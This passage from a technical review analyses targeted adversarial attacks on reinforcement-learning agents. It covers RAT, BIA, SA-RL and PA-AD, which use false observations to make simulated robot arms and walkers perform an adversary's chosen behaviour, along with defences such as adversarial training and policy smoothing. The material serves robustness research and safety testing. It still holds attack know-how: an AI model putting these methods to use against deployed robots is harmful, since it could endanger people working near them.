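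Those Q-values contain an optimistic assumption. $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ and then following the intention policy, but the victim also chooses the next action, and the adversary may not be able to control that choice.

Suppose the adversary wants a walking robot to get over a gap, which takes two moves. The robot can first "cross" or "stay". Crossing is worth 10 to the adversary if the second move succeeds and −10 if it fails, because the robot then falls in. Staying is worth 2 whatever happens next. The intention policy always completes the second move, so its critic assigns a value of 10 to crossing and 2 to staying. With a temperature of 1, and ignoring later entropy bonuses, the policy chooses to cross with probability 0.9997.

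Now let $p$ be the probability that the victim completes the second move. Crossing is worth

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10,$$

which is more than 2 only if $p > 0.6$.

| Probability that the victim completes the next move | Value of crossing | Value of staying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 2 | Cross |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2 | Cross |
| 0.6 | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | Stay |
| 0.3 | −4 | 2 | Stay |

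At $p = 0.5$, an adversary that always makes the victim cross averages 0, and one that always makes it stay gets 2. Yet the divergence in the first state is almost zero for the first adversary and 8.0 for the second, so the training loss strongly favours the worse plan. The adversary also trains to make the second move succeed, but that doesn't help if no false observation within the budget would produce that move.

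One remedy would be to train a second critic that assumes the manipulated victim keeps acting. This is possible in principle because the policy-evaluation step that Haarnoja and colleagues describe works for any fixed policy, but the critic would have to keep up with an adversary that is still changing. Another is to train the adversary directly on the learned reward that the victim collects, as Bai and colleagues do for comparison by adapting an earlier attack, SA-RL. This adversary encounters the victim's falls during training and can learn to avoid them, but it can discover the target behaviour only by manipulating a victim trained to do something else.

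Bai and colleagues also prove, under certain conditions, that the gradients of RAT's two losses shrink to zero during training. The proof doesn't show that the resulting adversary gets as much learned reward as it could, because the losses depend on the optimistic Q-values.

This matters more when mistakes can't be reversed. If a robot arm hesitates while closing a drawer, it can usually continue a moment later. RAT's main tests use drawers, windows, doors and faucets, so they probably provide little evidence about cases like the gap. Someone testing a robot that works near a staircase has more reason to worry.

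### Learning the policy directly from comparisons

Learning an intention policy from preference labels involves reward networks, a critic and an actor in sequence, and errors in one can spread to the next. Several methods omit the reward networks, and some of these also omit the critic.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model of human judgement, in which people prefer the segment with the higher total optimal advantage. With an entropy bonus, the optimal advantage is just the temperature times the log-probability of the action under the optimal policy:

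$$A^*(s,a) = \tau \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

The policy can therefore take the place of the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss stays the same, but the score of a segment is now

$$S = \sum_t \gamma^t\, \tau \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

As an example, suppose two segments have two steps each and $\tau = \gamma = 1$. If the policy gives the actions in the preferred segment probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, their product, $e^S$, is 0.30. If it gives the actions in the other segment probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the product is 0.12. The predicted probability of the judge's choice is then $0.30/(0.30+0.12) = 0.71$. Training raises this probability by making the preferred actions more likely relative to the others. The training is ordinary supervised learning, with no trial and error in the environment.

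On simulated robot-arm tasks, contrastive preference learning matched earlier methods based on reinforcement learning while running 1.6 times as fast and using a quarter of the parameters. With more comparisons per segment, it outperformed them on five of the six tasks. Hejna and colleagues prove that it finds the optimal policy if the judge follows the regret model and labels are unlimited. With limited labels, many policies fit equally well, including some that favour actions absent from every clip. An adversary would need to guard against this, since the intention policy has to give sensible actions wherever the victim goes.

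*Inverse Preference Learning*, which Hejna and Sadigh published in 2023, keeps the critic and the summed-reward model but drops the reward network. For a fixed policy, a Q-function already determines the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The algorithm puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the critic to the labels. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged but shifts all the Q-values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an extra 1 per step adds 100 to each Q-value. The values can therefore drift upwards without limit, so Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty that keeps the implied rewards small. On benchmarks with fixed datasets and human labels, their method was competitive with more complicated reward networks, and its results varied less from run to run.

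In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, a later paper, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) address a problem close to the obedience problem. They object that contrastive preference learning treats every clip as if the optimal policy had produced it. They instead score an action by $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $Q^{\pi}$ assumes that the policy that produced the clip keeps acting. In the gap example with $p = 0.5$, again ignoring entropy, crossing scores −10 and staying scores −8, so staying ranks higher. The optimal advantage is 0 for crossing and −8 for staying, so it ranks crossing higher, which repeats the intention policy's mistake. Computing the better score requires a record of which policy produced each segment. RAT could easily supply this, because the step at which one policy hands over to the other is known.

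Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, make a related assumption, that people judge a segment by adding up its reward and then estimating how well the policy they are watching would do from the final step onwards. They consider this more realistic than the regret model, because a judge may not know what the best policy would do. Their algorithm uses neither a reward network nor a critic. It collects several judgements of the same pair, converts the share of votes into a difference in value, and uses these differences to improve the policy. If 73% prefer the first segment, for example, the difference is about 1. In simulated robot control and language-model fine-tuning, the algorithm outperformed three other methods without reward models in most settings, with a larger advantage on longer tasks. Collecting repeated judgements would be a real burden for an adversary that relies on people.

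Other researchers have extended the direct approach to new kinds of labels, tasks and policies. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) applies contrastive preference learning to comparisons made by a model that interprets images and text. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on the same method for tasks with safety requirements. *RoDiF* (2026) uses preferences to fine-tune diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point.

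No published attack appears to have used any of these methods to set an adversary's target. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks based on a specially designed reward or a specific target policy, neither of which requires preference comparisons.

A direct method could probably replace the reward networks in RAT, since the KL loss needs only the intention policy's action probabilities. Inverse preference learning would fit more easily because it provides the Q-function that RAT needs to train its weighting function, and its summed-reward model matches RAT's scripted teacher. Contrastive preference learning would require changes to both the weighting function and the teacher, because it provides no separate Q-function and assumes a judge who compares segments by regret.

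## How well do learned targets guide attacks on trained agents?

Bai and colleagues tested RAT mainly on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does tasks such as opening a drawer or turning a faucet. They chose eight tasks and first trained victims that did them well. The adversary's budget was $\epsilon = 0.1$. A scripted teacher answered every comparison correctly, so the results show how well the method can work when the feedback has no errors.

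The adversary pursued two kinds of target. In the relocation tests, it tried to make the arm move an object to a different place than the victim had learned. In the opposite-task tests, it tried to make the arm do the reverse of its job, such as unlocking a door it had been trained to lock. An episode counted as a success only if the object ended up where the adversary wanted it.

RAT succeeded in about 85% of episodes on average in the relocation tests and about 91% in the opposite-task tests, but results varied considerably by task. Drawer Open averaged 99.1% and Faucet Open 84.4%, while Window Close averaged 72.5% with a standard deviation of 40 points. The largest standard deviation possible for a success rate with that average is $\sqrt{0.725 \times 0.275} \approx 0.45$, or 45 points, and it reaches that maximum only if every result is either 0% or 100%. The observed value is close to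 the maximum, so RAT must have closed the window almost every time in some runs and seldom in others. A tester who trained only one adversary and saw it fail could wrongly conclude that the victim was safe.

### Attacks that use only the reward

High success rates might only mean that these victims are easy to manipulate, so Bai and colleagues compared RAT with two earlier attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD. SA-RL, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, trains the adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary's action is the false observation, and in the original version the adversary gains whatever reward the victim loses.

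PA-AD, which Yanchao Sun and colleagues published in 2022, has two parts, a "director" and an "actor". The director learns which way to push the victim's action, and the actor uses the victim's network to find a false observation that pushes the action that way. A Meta-World observation consists of 39 numbers and an action of only four, so the director learns to choose far fewer numbers than SA-RL's adversary. But PA-AD needs white-box access to the victim.

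Bai and colleagues replaced the original aim of both attacks with a learned reward for the target behaviour, and gave them as many labels as RAT. They also ran oracle baselines, which received the ground-truth reward. They found that RAT induced the target behaviours better than either attack did with learned rewards. All the methods did better with a larger budget.

Equal numbers of labels don't guarantee equal information, though. Because RAT hands control to the intention policy, its judge soon sees the target behaviour well under way. If an SA-RL adversary's segments come only from the manipulated victim, many pairs will show two arms doing nothing like the target, and the judge's answers will provide little information. Some of RAT's advantage may therefore come from showing the judge more informative pairs rather than from making better use of the labels.

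### Why does the intention policy matter so much?

When Bai and colleagues removed the intention policy, the success rate fell from 99.1% to 21.7% on Drawer Open and from 84.4% to 0% on Faucet Open, so the learned reward was evidently not enough by itself.

The proposed explanation is distribution drift. The adversary keeps changing how the victim behaves, so the victim reaches states unlike those in the training data for the adversary and the reward networks. The learned reward may then be wrong in the states where the adversary depends on it.

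This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. RAT's main protection against drift is the handover, and removing that alone lowered success by only about 30 points on each of these tasks, whereas removing the intention policy lowered it by 77 and 84. Without the intention policy, the adversary loses a wanted action for every state, the experience collected after the handover, and the clips of competent behaviour for the judge. The ablation can't show how much each of these contributes. A cleaner experiment would keep the intention policy for collecting clips and experience, but train the adversary on the learned reward alone. If success stayed high, that would mean drift was the main problem, while a collapse would mean the adversary mainly needs to know which action to aim for.

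### Behaviours without a success rate

Opening a drawer is a convenient test because Meta-World already has a reward for it. Comparisons are more useful for targets that nobody has written a reward for, and Bai and colleagues also tested some of these. Their victims were Decision Transformers trained on D4RL, a public collection of recorded robot behaviour. A Decision Transformer chooses actions by predicting the next item in a sequence of states, actions and rewards, much as a language model predicts the next word.

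On their project website, Bai and colleagues show a simulated cheetah lifting a leg and doing a "90-degree push-up", and a two-legged walker standing on one foot and dancing on one leg. In their paper, the cheetah runs backwards instead of lifting a leg. These examples suggest that the method isn't limited to robot arms or to victims that learned by trial and error.

The evidence consists of pictures, without success rates. A picture can show that the walker stood on one foot at least once, but not how often, for how long, or how many attempts ended in a fall. Some of this would be easy to measure. A program could count the seconds that one foot stays off the ground, and people who hadn't given the labels could watch unselected clips and say what the walker appeared to be doing. Until someone does this, RAT's best numbers are for behaviours that an adversary could have targeted without comparisons.

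### Targets from demonstrations

The Behavior Imitation Attack, or BIA, which Yamabe and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, specifies the target with demonstrations. It treats the victim as part of the environment. If the adversary shows the victim $\tilde s$ when the true state is $s$, the probability that the next state is $s'$ is

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \tilde s) = \sum_a \pi_v(a \mid \tilde s)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

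The adversary doesn't need to know either factor in the sum or have access to the inside of the victim's network, because it can show the victim a false observation and see what happens, as SA-RL does. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the demonstrations from the manipulated victim's behaviour, and the adversary earns a reward when the two are hard to tell apart. This reward is also learned, but from examples of the target behaviour instead of judgements about it.

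Yamabe and colleagues tested two levels of access. In the black-box version the adversary sees the victim's observations and actions, and in the no-box version it sees only the observations. In both, it can alter the observations by up to 0.3, measured after each reading is rescaled to a standard size. The demonstrations were 20 episodes from a policy fully trained on the target task.

The targets were ten Meta-World tasks, each the opposite of what the victim had learned. The researchers compared BIA with random noise and with SA-RL and PA-AD, which both received the true reward for the target task. They also tested a one-step attack, which used the target policy itself and white-box access to bring the victim's action as close as possible to the target policy's at each step. The table gives success rates over 50 episodes.

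| Target | Random noise | One-step attack | PA-AD, true reward | SA-RL, true reward | BIA, black-box | BIA, no-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 0% | 8% | 82% | 100% | 72% | 74% |
| Open window | 0% | 8% | 2% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Close drawer | 22% | 68% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Open drawer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Close faucet | 0% | 0% | 4% | 68% | 68% | 60% |
| Open faucet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 8% |
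| Press handle | 2% | 16% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Pull handle | 0% | 6% | 70% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Lock door | 0% | 4% | 4% | 46% | 50% | 42% |
| Unlock door | 0% | 0% | 62% | 68% | 64% | 62% |
| Average | 2% | 11% | 39% | 58% | 58% | 55% |

BIA with demonstrations did as well on average as SA-RL with the true reward, and the no-box version, which can't see the victim's actions, did almost as well. Yamabe and colleagues think the missing actions mattered little because these simulations are deterministic, so the change from one state to the next reveals the action. The gap might well be larger in a noisier environment.

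Success varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Random noise alone closed the drawer in 22% of episodes, but no attack ever opened it. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the hardest targets require states and actions too far from the victim's normal behaviour. With small budgets, attacks on the easier targets succeeded completely in some episodes and failed completely in others. The researchers suspect that some starting positions call for actions the victim rarely takes.

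Reward errors caused by distribution drift cannot explain why SA-RL never opened the drawer or the faucet, because it used the true reward, which is correct in every state. Even an adversary that knows the target behaviour perfectly can still fail to find a sequence of false observations that produces it, and such a sequence may not exist within the budget.

#### Why these figures can't be compared with RAT's

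RAT's 91% on opposite tasks is hard to compare with BIA's 58%, because Yamabe and colleagues didn't include RAT among their baselines and the experiments differ. RAT's victims learned with soft actor-critic and BIA's with PPO, and one algorithm may produce policies that are easier to manipulate. Only RAT had white-box access. RAT's nominal budget was smaller, at 0.1 against BIA's 0.3, but the budgets are comparable only if both teams scaled the observations in the same way.

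The one-step attack started with a finished target policy, which RAT lacks when its training begins, but still succeeded in only 11% of episodes. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the attack optimising each step separately and ignoring what comes later. Yet RAT's main loss also compares the victim's action with the wanted action one state at a time. RAT differs in having a weighting function and in training a network on many states instead of solving each one afresh. It isn't clear whether these differences are enough to explain the gap between the two attacks' results. Finding out would require running both on the same victims.

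#### How much does a better target help?

Yamabe and colleagues also varied the demonstrator's skill, which helps show whether an attack fails because the target is poor or because the victim is hard to manipulate. The table shows how much of the target task's reward the demonstrator earned, and how much the manipulated victim earned after BIA had trained on those demonstrations.

| Target | Demonstrator's reward | Manipulated victim's reward |
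|---|---|---|
| Close window | 803 | 777 |
| Close window | 3,389 | 3,298 |
| Close window | 4,543 | 3,962 |
| Open window | 461 | 358 |
| Open window | 2,076 | 585 |
| Open window | 4,508 | 566 |

A better demonstrator led to a better attack for closing the window, but for opening it, improvement beyond the middle level made no difference because the adversary couldn't get the victim to follow. The same should be true of an intention policy learned from comparisons, so more labels are worth collecting only while the attack still follows the intention policy closely.

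Reward can also be a poor measure of success. On the faucet-opening task, BIA's victim collected 3,031 points, two thirds of the demonstrator's 4,544, but opened the faucet in only 12% of episodes. Meta-World rewards partial progress, so a victim can collect a lot of reward without completing the task.

Imitating a target policy closely sometimes makes an attack less effective. In another set of tests, the victims were simulated walking robots with deliberately modest training, and the adversary wanted them to move faster. SA-RL, which used the true reward, beat BIA on a four-legged robot (4,681 to 4,423) and on the simulated cheetah (4,023 to 3,602), though BIA was slightly ahead on a one-legged hopper. On the cheetah, SA-RL's victim also outperformed the target policy, which earned 3,688. Yamabe and colleagues argue that BIA keeps correcting a victim that already runs well in its own style,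 which disrupts its gait. RAT could have the same problem, because it also pulls the victim towards one policy. This pull may help when the adversary cares how the robot moves, such as making it limp, but hurt when only speed matters.

Attacking a victim that sees images was even harder for an adversary without white-box access. In a small maze game that gave the victim its position as coordinates, BIA raised the victim's score to 0.94, compared with 0.96 for the target policy. When the victim saw an image of the maze instead, BIA raised its score only to 0.48, from 0.37 without an attack. PA-AD, which had white-box access, raised it to 0.92.

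### When would an adversary have only judgements?

Yamabe and colleagues criticise RAT for needing white-box access, three separate optimisation procedures and, usually, thousands of labels. They think the labels alone make it impractical. BIA did nearly as well with four demonstrations as with 20, and did worse only with one, probably because a single episode covers too few starting positions.

They also write that an adversary can easily prepare demonstrations by performing the desired behaviour a few times. Their experiments don't test this, because the demonstrators were policies trained on Meta-World's own reward functions. An adversary that has such a function can already state its target in code. The comparison between four episodes and thousands of labels also leaves out the training needed to produce the demonstrator.

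Demonstrations are sometimes easy to obtain. Another machine may already do what the adversary wants, such as a car that drives to a particular shop or slows down at a particular crossing. The no-box version makes demonstrations easier to obtain because it needs only the states, not the actions. For example, a person might guide a robot arm through the movement by hand and record the joint angles.

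Judgements remain useful where nobody can perform the behaviour and no program already produces it, as with the cheetah's push-up. They may also help a safety engineer who has only a vague fear, such as an arm moving threateningly close to the person beside it, and cannot describe the movement in advance. For a standard task such as closing a window, however, demonstrations or a hand-written reward would usually take less effort.

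An adversary could also combine the methods by learning an intention policy from comparisons, letting that policy control the robot for 20 episodes, and using the recordings as demonstrations for BIA. This attack wouldn't need white-box access, but it would still need the labels. It would also inherit any mistake in the intention policy, as the experiment with weaker demonstrators shows.

### Does training against attacks protect the victim?

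Bai and colleagues used RAT to attack agents and also to make them more robust, by combining it with two existing defences, ATLA and WocaR. ATLA alternates between improving an adversary and training the victim to withstand it. WocaR trains the victim to do well under an estimate of the worst possible attack, and also discourages sudden changes of action in critical states. The combined methods, RAT-ATLA and RAT-WocaR, improved the agents' rewards under several attacks, with some exceptions.

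Yamabe and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In their conference slides, they describe adversarial training as "ineffective" against attacks with a target behaviour, and recommend policy smoothing, which trains the victim to act similarly when its observations are similar. In their paper, they test six defences on the ten opposite-task targets, and the table shows the results averaged over those targets. The last column uses the highest reward that any of the six attacks earned for the adversary on each target, so lower values mean a better defence. For comparison, random noise earned about 1,000 against an undefended victim.

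| Defence | Victim's own reward, no attack | Adversary's highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,500 | 3,200 |
| ATLA (adversarial training) | 4,500 | 2,900 |
| PA-ATLA (adversarial training with PA-AD) | 4,100 | 2,500 |
| RAD (limits the reward lost to an attack) | 4,300 | 2,300 |
| WocaR (worst case, partial smoothing) | 3,500 | 1,700 |
| SA-PPO (smoothing at all times) | 3,500 | 800 |
| TDRT (smoothing mostly at early steps) | 4,200 | 1,500 |

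Adversarial training with ATLA reduced the adversary's reward for pulling the handle from 4,268 to 532, so "ineffective" is a little strong. But the adversary's reward for opening the faucet rose from 3,031 without a defence to 4,383 with ATLA, so the training seems to have made that victim easier to steer.

The two teams' findings don't really conflict, because their victims trained against different adversaries. Yamabe and colleagues trained victims against an adversary that tried to lower their reward. A victim can learn to resist this and still be easy to steer towards some other behaviour. Bai and colleagues trained victims against an adversary that pursued a learned target. This training makes sense for developers who know which failure they fear, but it is less useful when they don't know what a real attacker would want.

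The measures may differ too. Bai and colleagues report average episode rewards. If these are rewards for the victim's own task, as is usual in such tests, they measure how well the victim still performs that task, not how often it does what the adversary wants. WocaR also includes some smoothing, so part of RAT-WocaR's strength may have little to do with the learned target. A more informative test would train a victim to resist one learned target and then attack it with several others.

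#### Why smoothing works without knowing the target

Smoothing limits how much the adversary can change the victim's actions, whatever the adversary wants. Yamabe and colleagues express this as a bound on $G$, the extra target reward that an attack can produce. Leaving the constants in a single factor $C$, the bound has the form

$$G^2 \le C \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_v(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\tilde\pi_v(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

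The divergence measures how much the false observations change the victim's choice of action. If this change is small, $G$ must be small for every target. The target affects only $C$, through the largest reward it can give, so the defender doesn't need to know what the adversary wants.

The factor $\gamma^t$ gives more weight to early steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a change at step 100 counts 37% as much as one at the start, and a change at step 300 only 5%. Yamabe and colleagues therefore designed TDRT to smooth the policy strongly at first and less as the episode goes on, which leaves the victim freer to perform its own task later. The weighting partly reflects an assumption that the adversary values early reward more than late reward, which may not hold for an adversary that wants a particular event to happen near the end of an episode.

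Victims trained with TDRT earned an average of 28% more on their own tasks than those trained with SA-PPO, but two tasks account for most of this, and the median gain was about 13%. TDRT didn't protect the victim when the adversary's target was closing the drawer. The adversary earned 4,860, slightly more than against a victim with no defence, and varying the strength of the smoothing didn't solve the problem. For pressing the handle, the adversary's best result against TDRT is 1,928 in the paper's main comparison, but the full list of attacks includes an SA-RL result of 4,067. The averages above use the higher figure.

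With strong enough smoothing, SA-PPO stopped the adversary from closing the drawer, but the victim also did worse at its own task, opening the drawer. With weaker smoothing, the victim earned a reward of 4,129, but the adversary could still close the drawer and earned 4,809. Doubling the smoothing strength cut the adversary's reward to 5 and the victim's to 2,183.

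## How many comparisons have experiments needed?

Someone has to answer the comparisons before developers can attack a victim with a learned target or train it to resist one. Yamabe and colleagues object that RAT usually needs thousands of comparisons. In RAT's main experiments, a program answered them all almost instantly, so the results don't show how long people would take.

### RAT's label budgets

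Bai and colleagues allowed 9,000 labels for each of the eight relocation targets and from 1,000 to 7,000 for each of the eight opposite-task targets. The table also gives the average success rate and the success threshold, which is how close the object had to come to its goal position.

| Opposite-task target | Labels | Success threshold | RAT's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 1,000 | 5 cm | 99.0% |
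| Drawer Close | 3,000 | 5.5 cm | 92.0% |
| Window Open | 5,000 | 5 cm | 77.5% |
| Faucet Open | 5,000 | 7 cm | 81.5% |
| Faucet Close | 5,000 | 7 cm | 96.0% |
| Drawer Open | 7,000 | 3 cm | 85.5% |
| Door Lock | 7,000 | 2 cm | 99.0% |
| Door Unlock | 7,000 | 2 cm | 98.5% |

A budget is the number of labels the adversary could use, which may be more than it needed. Comparing the rows doesn't show the effect of extra labels either, because the researchers presumably gave more labels to targets they found harder. That would explain why RAT did better on Window Close with 1,000 labels than on Window Open with 5,000.

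### What happens with fewer labels?

Bai and colleagues tested how the number of labels affects RAT's success on one relocation target, Drawer Open, and one opposite-task target, Faucet Close. The table gives the average success rate and its standard deviation.

| Labels | Drawer Open (relocation) | Faucet Close (opposite task) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | not tested | 69.7% ± 35.2 |
| 3,000 | 65.7% ± 37.1 | 79.0% ± 16.2 |
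| 5,000 | 86.7% ± 18.1 | 95.3% ± 9.2 |
| 7,000 | 95.7% ± 13.6 | 95.3% ± 7.6 |
| 9,000 | 97.0% ± 6.9 | not tested |

On Drawer Open, the first 2,000 extra labels added 21 percentage points, the next 2,000 added 9, and the last 2,000 added only 1.3. That last gain may not be real. Elsewhere, the paper reports success rates of 97.5% and 99.1% for the same target in two tests, apparently with the same 9,000 labels, so repeating the experiment can change the result by more than 1.3 points. Faucet Close improved less smoothly, with its largest gain between 3,000 and 5,000 labels, and then stopped improving.

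The success rate on Drawer Open rose by 31.3 percentage points when the number of labels increased from 3,000 to 9,000. The paper describes this as an increase of 47.6%, which is the relative increase, $31.3/65.7$.

Extra labels also made the results more consistent. The standard deviation fell partly because a success rate close to 100% has little room to vary, but results on Drawer Open became steadier even after allowing for this. The deviation there fell from 78% of the largest value possible for the average success rate at 3,000 labels to 40% at 9,000. A tester who can train only one adversary may care more about consistency than about the average.

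The test probably doesn't separate the effect of the number of labels from the effect of their timing. At RAT's usual rate, 3,000 labels run out in a third of the time that 9,000 last. If Bai and colleagues kept to that rate, the smaller budget left the reward fixed while the robot's behaviour was still changing. Christiano and colleagues had already found that labels collected only at the start of training can teach just part of a task. Spreading 3,000 labels over the longer period might therefore work better than the table suggests.

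More labels did little to help the two attacks that had no intention policy. On Drawer Open, SA-RL succeeded in 28.0% of episodes with 7,000 labels and in 13.0% with 9,000, while PA-AD never succeeded with any number of labels tested. Bai and colleagues think the fixed victim limits how much these attacks can explore, so extra labels may only have added uninformative pairs.

### How long would a person take?

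If a person needs 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, they would take about 6 to 11 minutes to label one of RAT's batches of 128 and 7.5 to 12.5 hours to label all 9,000 comparisons. Labelling 1,000 comparisons would take 50 to 83 minutes.

The assumed time per comparison comes from Christiano and colleagues, whose contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average. Their other figures are similar: the researchers themselves answered 900 comparisons in less than an hour to teach a backflip, or under 4 seconds each, and estimated that 5,000 labels take about 5 hours, or 3.6 seconds each. Lee and colleagues report at most an hour of human time for up to 200 comparisons. That allows up to 18 seconds each, but the judges may have answered faster.

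These times are for clips of one or two seconds. They should also apply to RAT's 50-step segments if a tester plays them at a similar speed, since the robot clips in the 2017 experiments lasted 1.5 seconds and contained 15 to 60 steps. If each segment took five seconds to watch, the estimate would be too low.

The labelling would not be expensive. Christiano and colleagues priced 5,000 labels at about $36, using the US minimum wage, and the computing for one Atari experiment at about $25. At the same hourly rate, 9,000 labels would cost roughly $55 to $90. That makes Yamabe and colleagues' objection less convincing for a company that wants to test one robot against one feared behaviour. The schedule may be a bigger problem than the cost, because the judge has to return about 70 times during training. In the 2017 experiments, one contractor's irregular labelling led to irregular progress in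 training a simulated one-legged robot.

The total for a research project is much larger. RAT's sixteen robot-arm targets have a combined budget of 112,000 labels. People would have needed roughly 930 to 1,560 hours to supply those labels, not counting the labels for SA-RL and PA-AD. Bai and colleagues ran each experiment ten times. The time required is probably why the researchers used a scripted teacher. The estimates assume that a person's answers are as useful as the scripted teacher's, which may be too optimistic because people make mistakes.

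### How do RAT's numbers compare with others?

The earlier counts in the table below, from Christiano and colleagues (2017) and Lee and colleagues (2021), are mainly of historical interest because newer methods use fewer labels. RAT uses Lee and colleagues' method, PEBBLE, to learn its intention policy. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents on six Meta-World tasks with a method that chooses clips that are easy to compare and directs exploration towards states the judge seems to prefer.

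| Year | What the agent learned | Who answered | Labels per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Eight simulated robot tasks | People | 700 |
| 2017 | Seven Atari games | People | 5,500 |
| 2017 | Three new behaviours, including a backflip | People | 800–1,300 |
| 2021 | Four new behaviours, including a backflip | People | 50–200 |
| 2021 | Three walking and running tasks | Program | 400–1,400 |
| 2021 | Four Meta-World tasks | Program | 2,500–10,000 |
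| 2021 | Two harder Meta-World tasks | Program | 25,000–50,000 |
| 2025 | RAT's sixteen Meta-World targets | Program | 1,000–9,000 |
| 2025 | Six Meta-World tasks, with SENIOR | Program | 250–1,000 |

In all the Meta-World counts, programs made the comparisons. The human counts are for walking robots, other simple simulated machines and Atari games, so they don't show how many comparisons a person would need to make to teach a robot arm to close a window.

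The standard of success also differs between rows. In the 2017 robot tasks, 700 labels were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. The same method had more trouble with Atari games, and with 5,500 human labels it failed to get past the first level of one. The researchers judged the new behaviours by watching them. The backflip took 900 comparisons in 2017 and 50 in 2021, but these counts are hard to compare because neither study measured how reliably the robot flipped, and the 2017 robot had also learned to land upright and flip again.

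SENIOR's results suggest that RAT may not need thousands of labels. SENIOR's stronger version averaged a 97% success rate on the six tasks. On Door Lock, it reached nearly 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more to match that. RAT's budget for Door Lock was 7,000 labels. But Ni and colleagues measured the success of agents that controlled the robot directly. RAT has to make a victim do the task through false observations, and its learned reward must also be accurate in the awkward positions that the victim reaches on the way.

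Ni and colleagues also ran PEBBLE with the same small budgets, which indicates more directly what RAT's intention policy might achieve with fewer labels. With 250 labels, PEBBLE succeeded 82% of the time on Door Lock, 60% on Window Close and 20% on Window Open. With 1,000 labels, it succeeded 52% of the time on Door Unlock. With budgets this small and no other change, RAT's intention policy would probably have been adequate for some targets and poor for others, such as Window Open, where an adversary could expect to gain little from imitating it.

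### Why do some targets need more labels?

Large differences between tasks persist in newer work. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that plans ahead with a learned model of the environment. The experiments used simulated answers, with budgets typical of earlier studies. The method's success rate, averaged over training, was 97.8% for closing a door, 77.7% for opening a drawer, 36.4% for sweeping an object into a hole and 29.9% for hammering a nail. Two older methods also scored above 90% on the door and below 10% on the hammer. Averaging over training penalises slow learning, so these figures understate how well the agents eventually did, but the same tasks were hard for all three methods.

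One likely cause is how often the target appears in early segments. Suppose the algorithm draws pairs at random and 1% of the stored segments show the window closing. About 2% of pairs will include such a segment, which is two or three pairs in a batch of 128. If 10% of the segments show it, about 24 pairs will include one. A scripted teacher can still give useful answers on the other pairs, because Meta-World's rewards increase with partial progress, such as moving towards the handle. A person looking only for a closed window might call many of those pairs equal.

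RAT probably has an advantage here on opposite tasks. A victim that opens windows already brings the arm to the handle, so the judge doesn't have to wait for the arm to find it by chance. An agent learning to hammer from scratch doesn't have this advantage, because it must pick up the hammer before any clip can show a nail going in.

The required precision also affects how many comparisons are needed. To place a door lock within 2 cm of its goal, the learned reward has to distinguish between positions that look almost the same, and it can learn to do this only from comparisons of clips near the goal. The three opposite-task targets with the strictest thresholds, Door Lock, Door Unlock and Drawer Open, all had budgets of 7,000. But precision can't explain all the differences, because the two window targets have the same 5 cm threshold but budgets of 1,000 and 5,000, and the faucets have the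 loosest threshold but needed more labels than closing the window.

Goals that move between episodes also make the reward harder to learn. Lee and colleagues varied the starting and goal positions in all their Meta-World experiments. A reward that favoured one spot on the table would have failed in the next episode, so the reward had to depend on where the object was relative to the goal.

Raw label counts are misleading because segment lengths differ. Lee and colleagues used 10-step segments on Meta-World, while RAT uses 50-step segments. PEBBLE's largest budget, 50,000 labels, therefore covered 1,000,000 steps of behaviour, counting both segments in each pair, and RAT's 9,000 labels covered nearly as many, 900,000. The two sets of labels aren't necessarily equally informative, because a judge gives only one answer per pair however long the segments are. In a separate test with a four-legged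 walking robot, Lee and colleagues found that the agent learned more from longer segments than from single steps. SENIOR also uses 50-step segments, so longer segments can't explain its smaller budgets.

The number of comparisons needed also depends on whether the target is a position or a style of movement. A window closes once in an episode, so if a 500-step episode is cut into ten segments, perhaps only one shows the window closing. Once a robot starts limping, the limp is visible in nearly every segment, which gives the judge many more chances to express a preference about it. This may partly explain why people could teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200 comparisons, while programs used thousands to teach an arm to open a window. Another reason is surely that the leg did not have to come within 2 cm of a target.

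A style can still take many labels to learn if the judge cares about small details or the order of events. Bai and colleagues don't report how many labels RAT needed for the cheetah's push-up or the walker's dance. The closest guide is the human experiments on new behaviours, which used between 50 and 1,300 labels, but those agents controlled their own bodies and never had to steer a victim.

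## What reduces the number of comparisons, and is there a minimum?

Many of the thousands of labels in RAT's budgets probably did little to improve the reward networks. Researchers have tried to avoid this waste by choosing more informative comparisons and by making the agent produce clips that are more useful to compare.

### Asking where the reward networks disagree

Christiano and colleagues' rule favours pairs on which the reward networks disagree, and its benefit can be calculated. For example, three networks might predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that the judge prefers the first segment of pair A, while all three predict 0.5 for pair B. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs.

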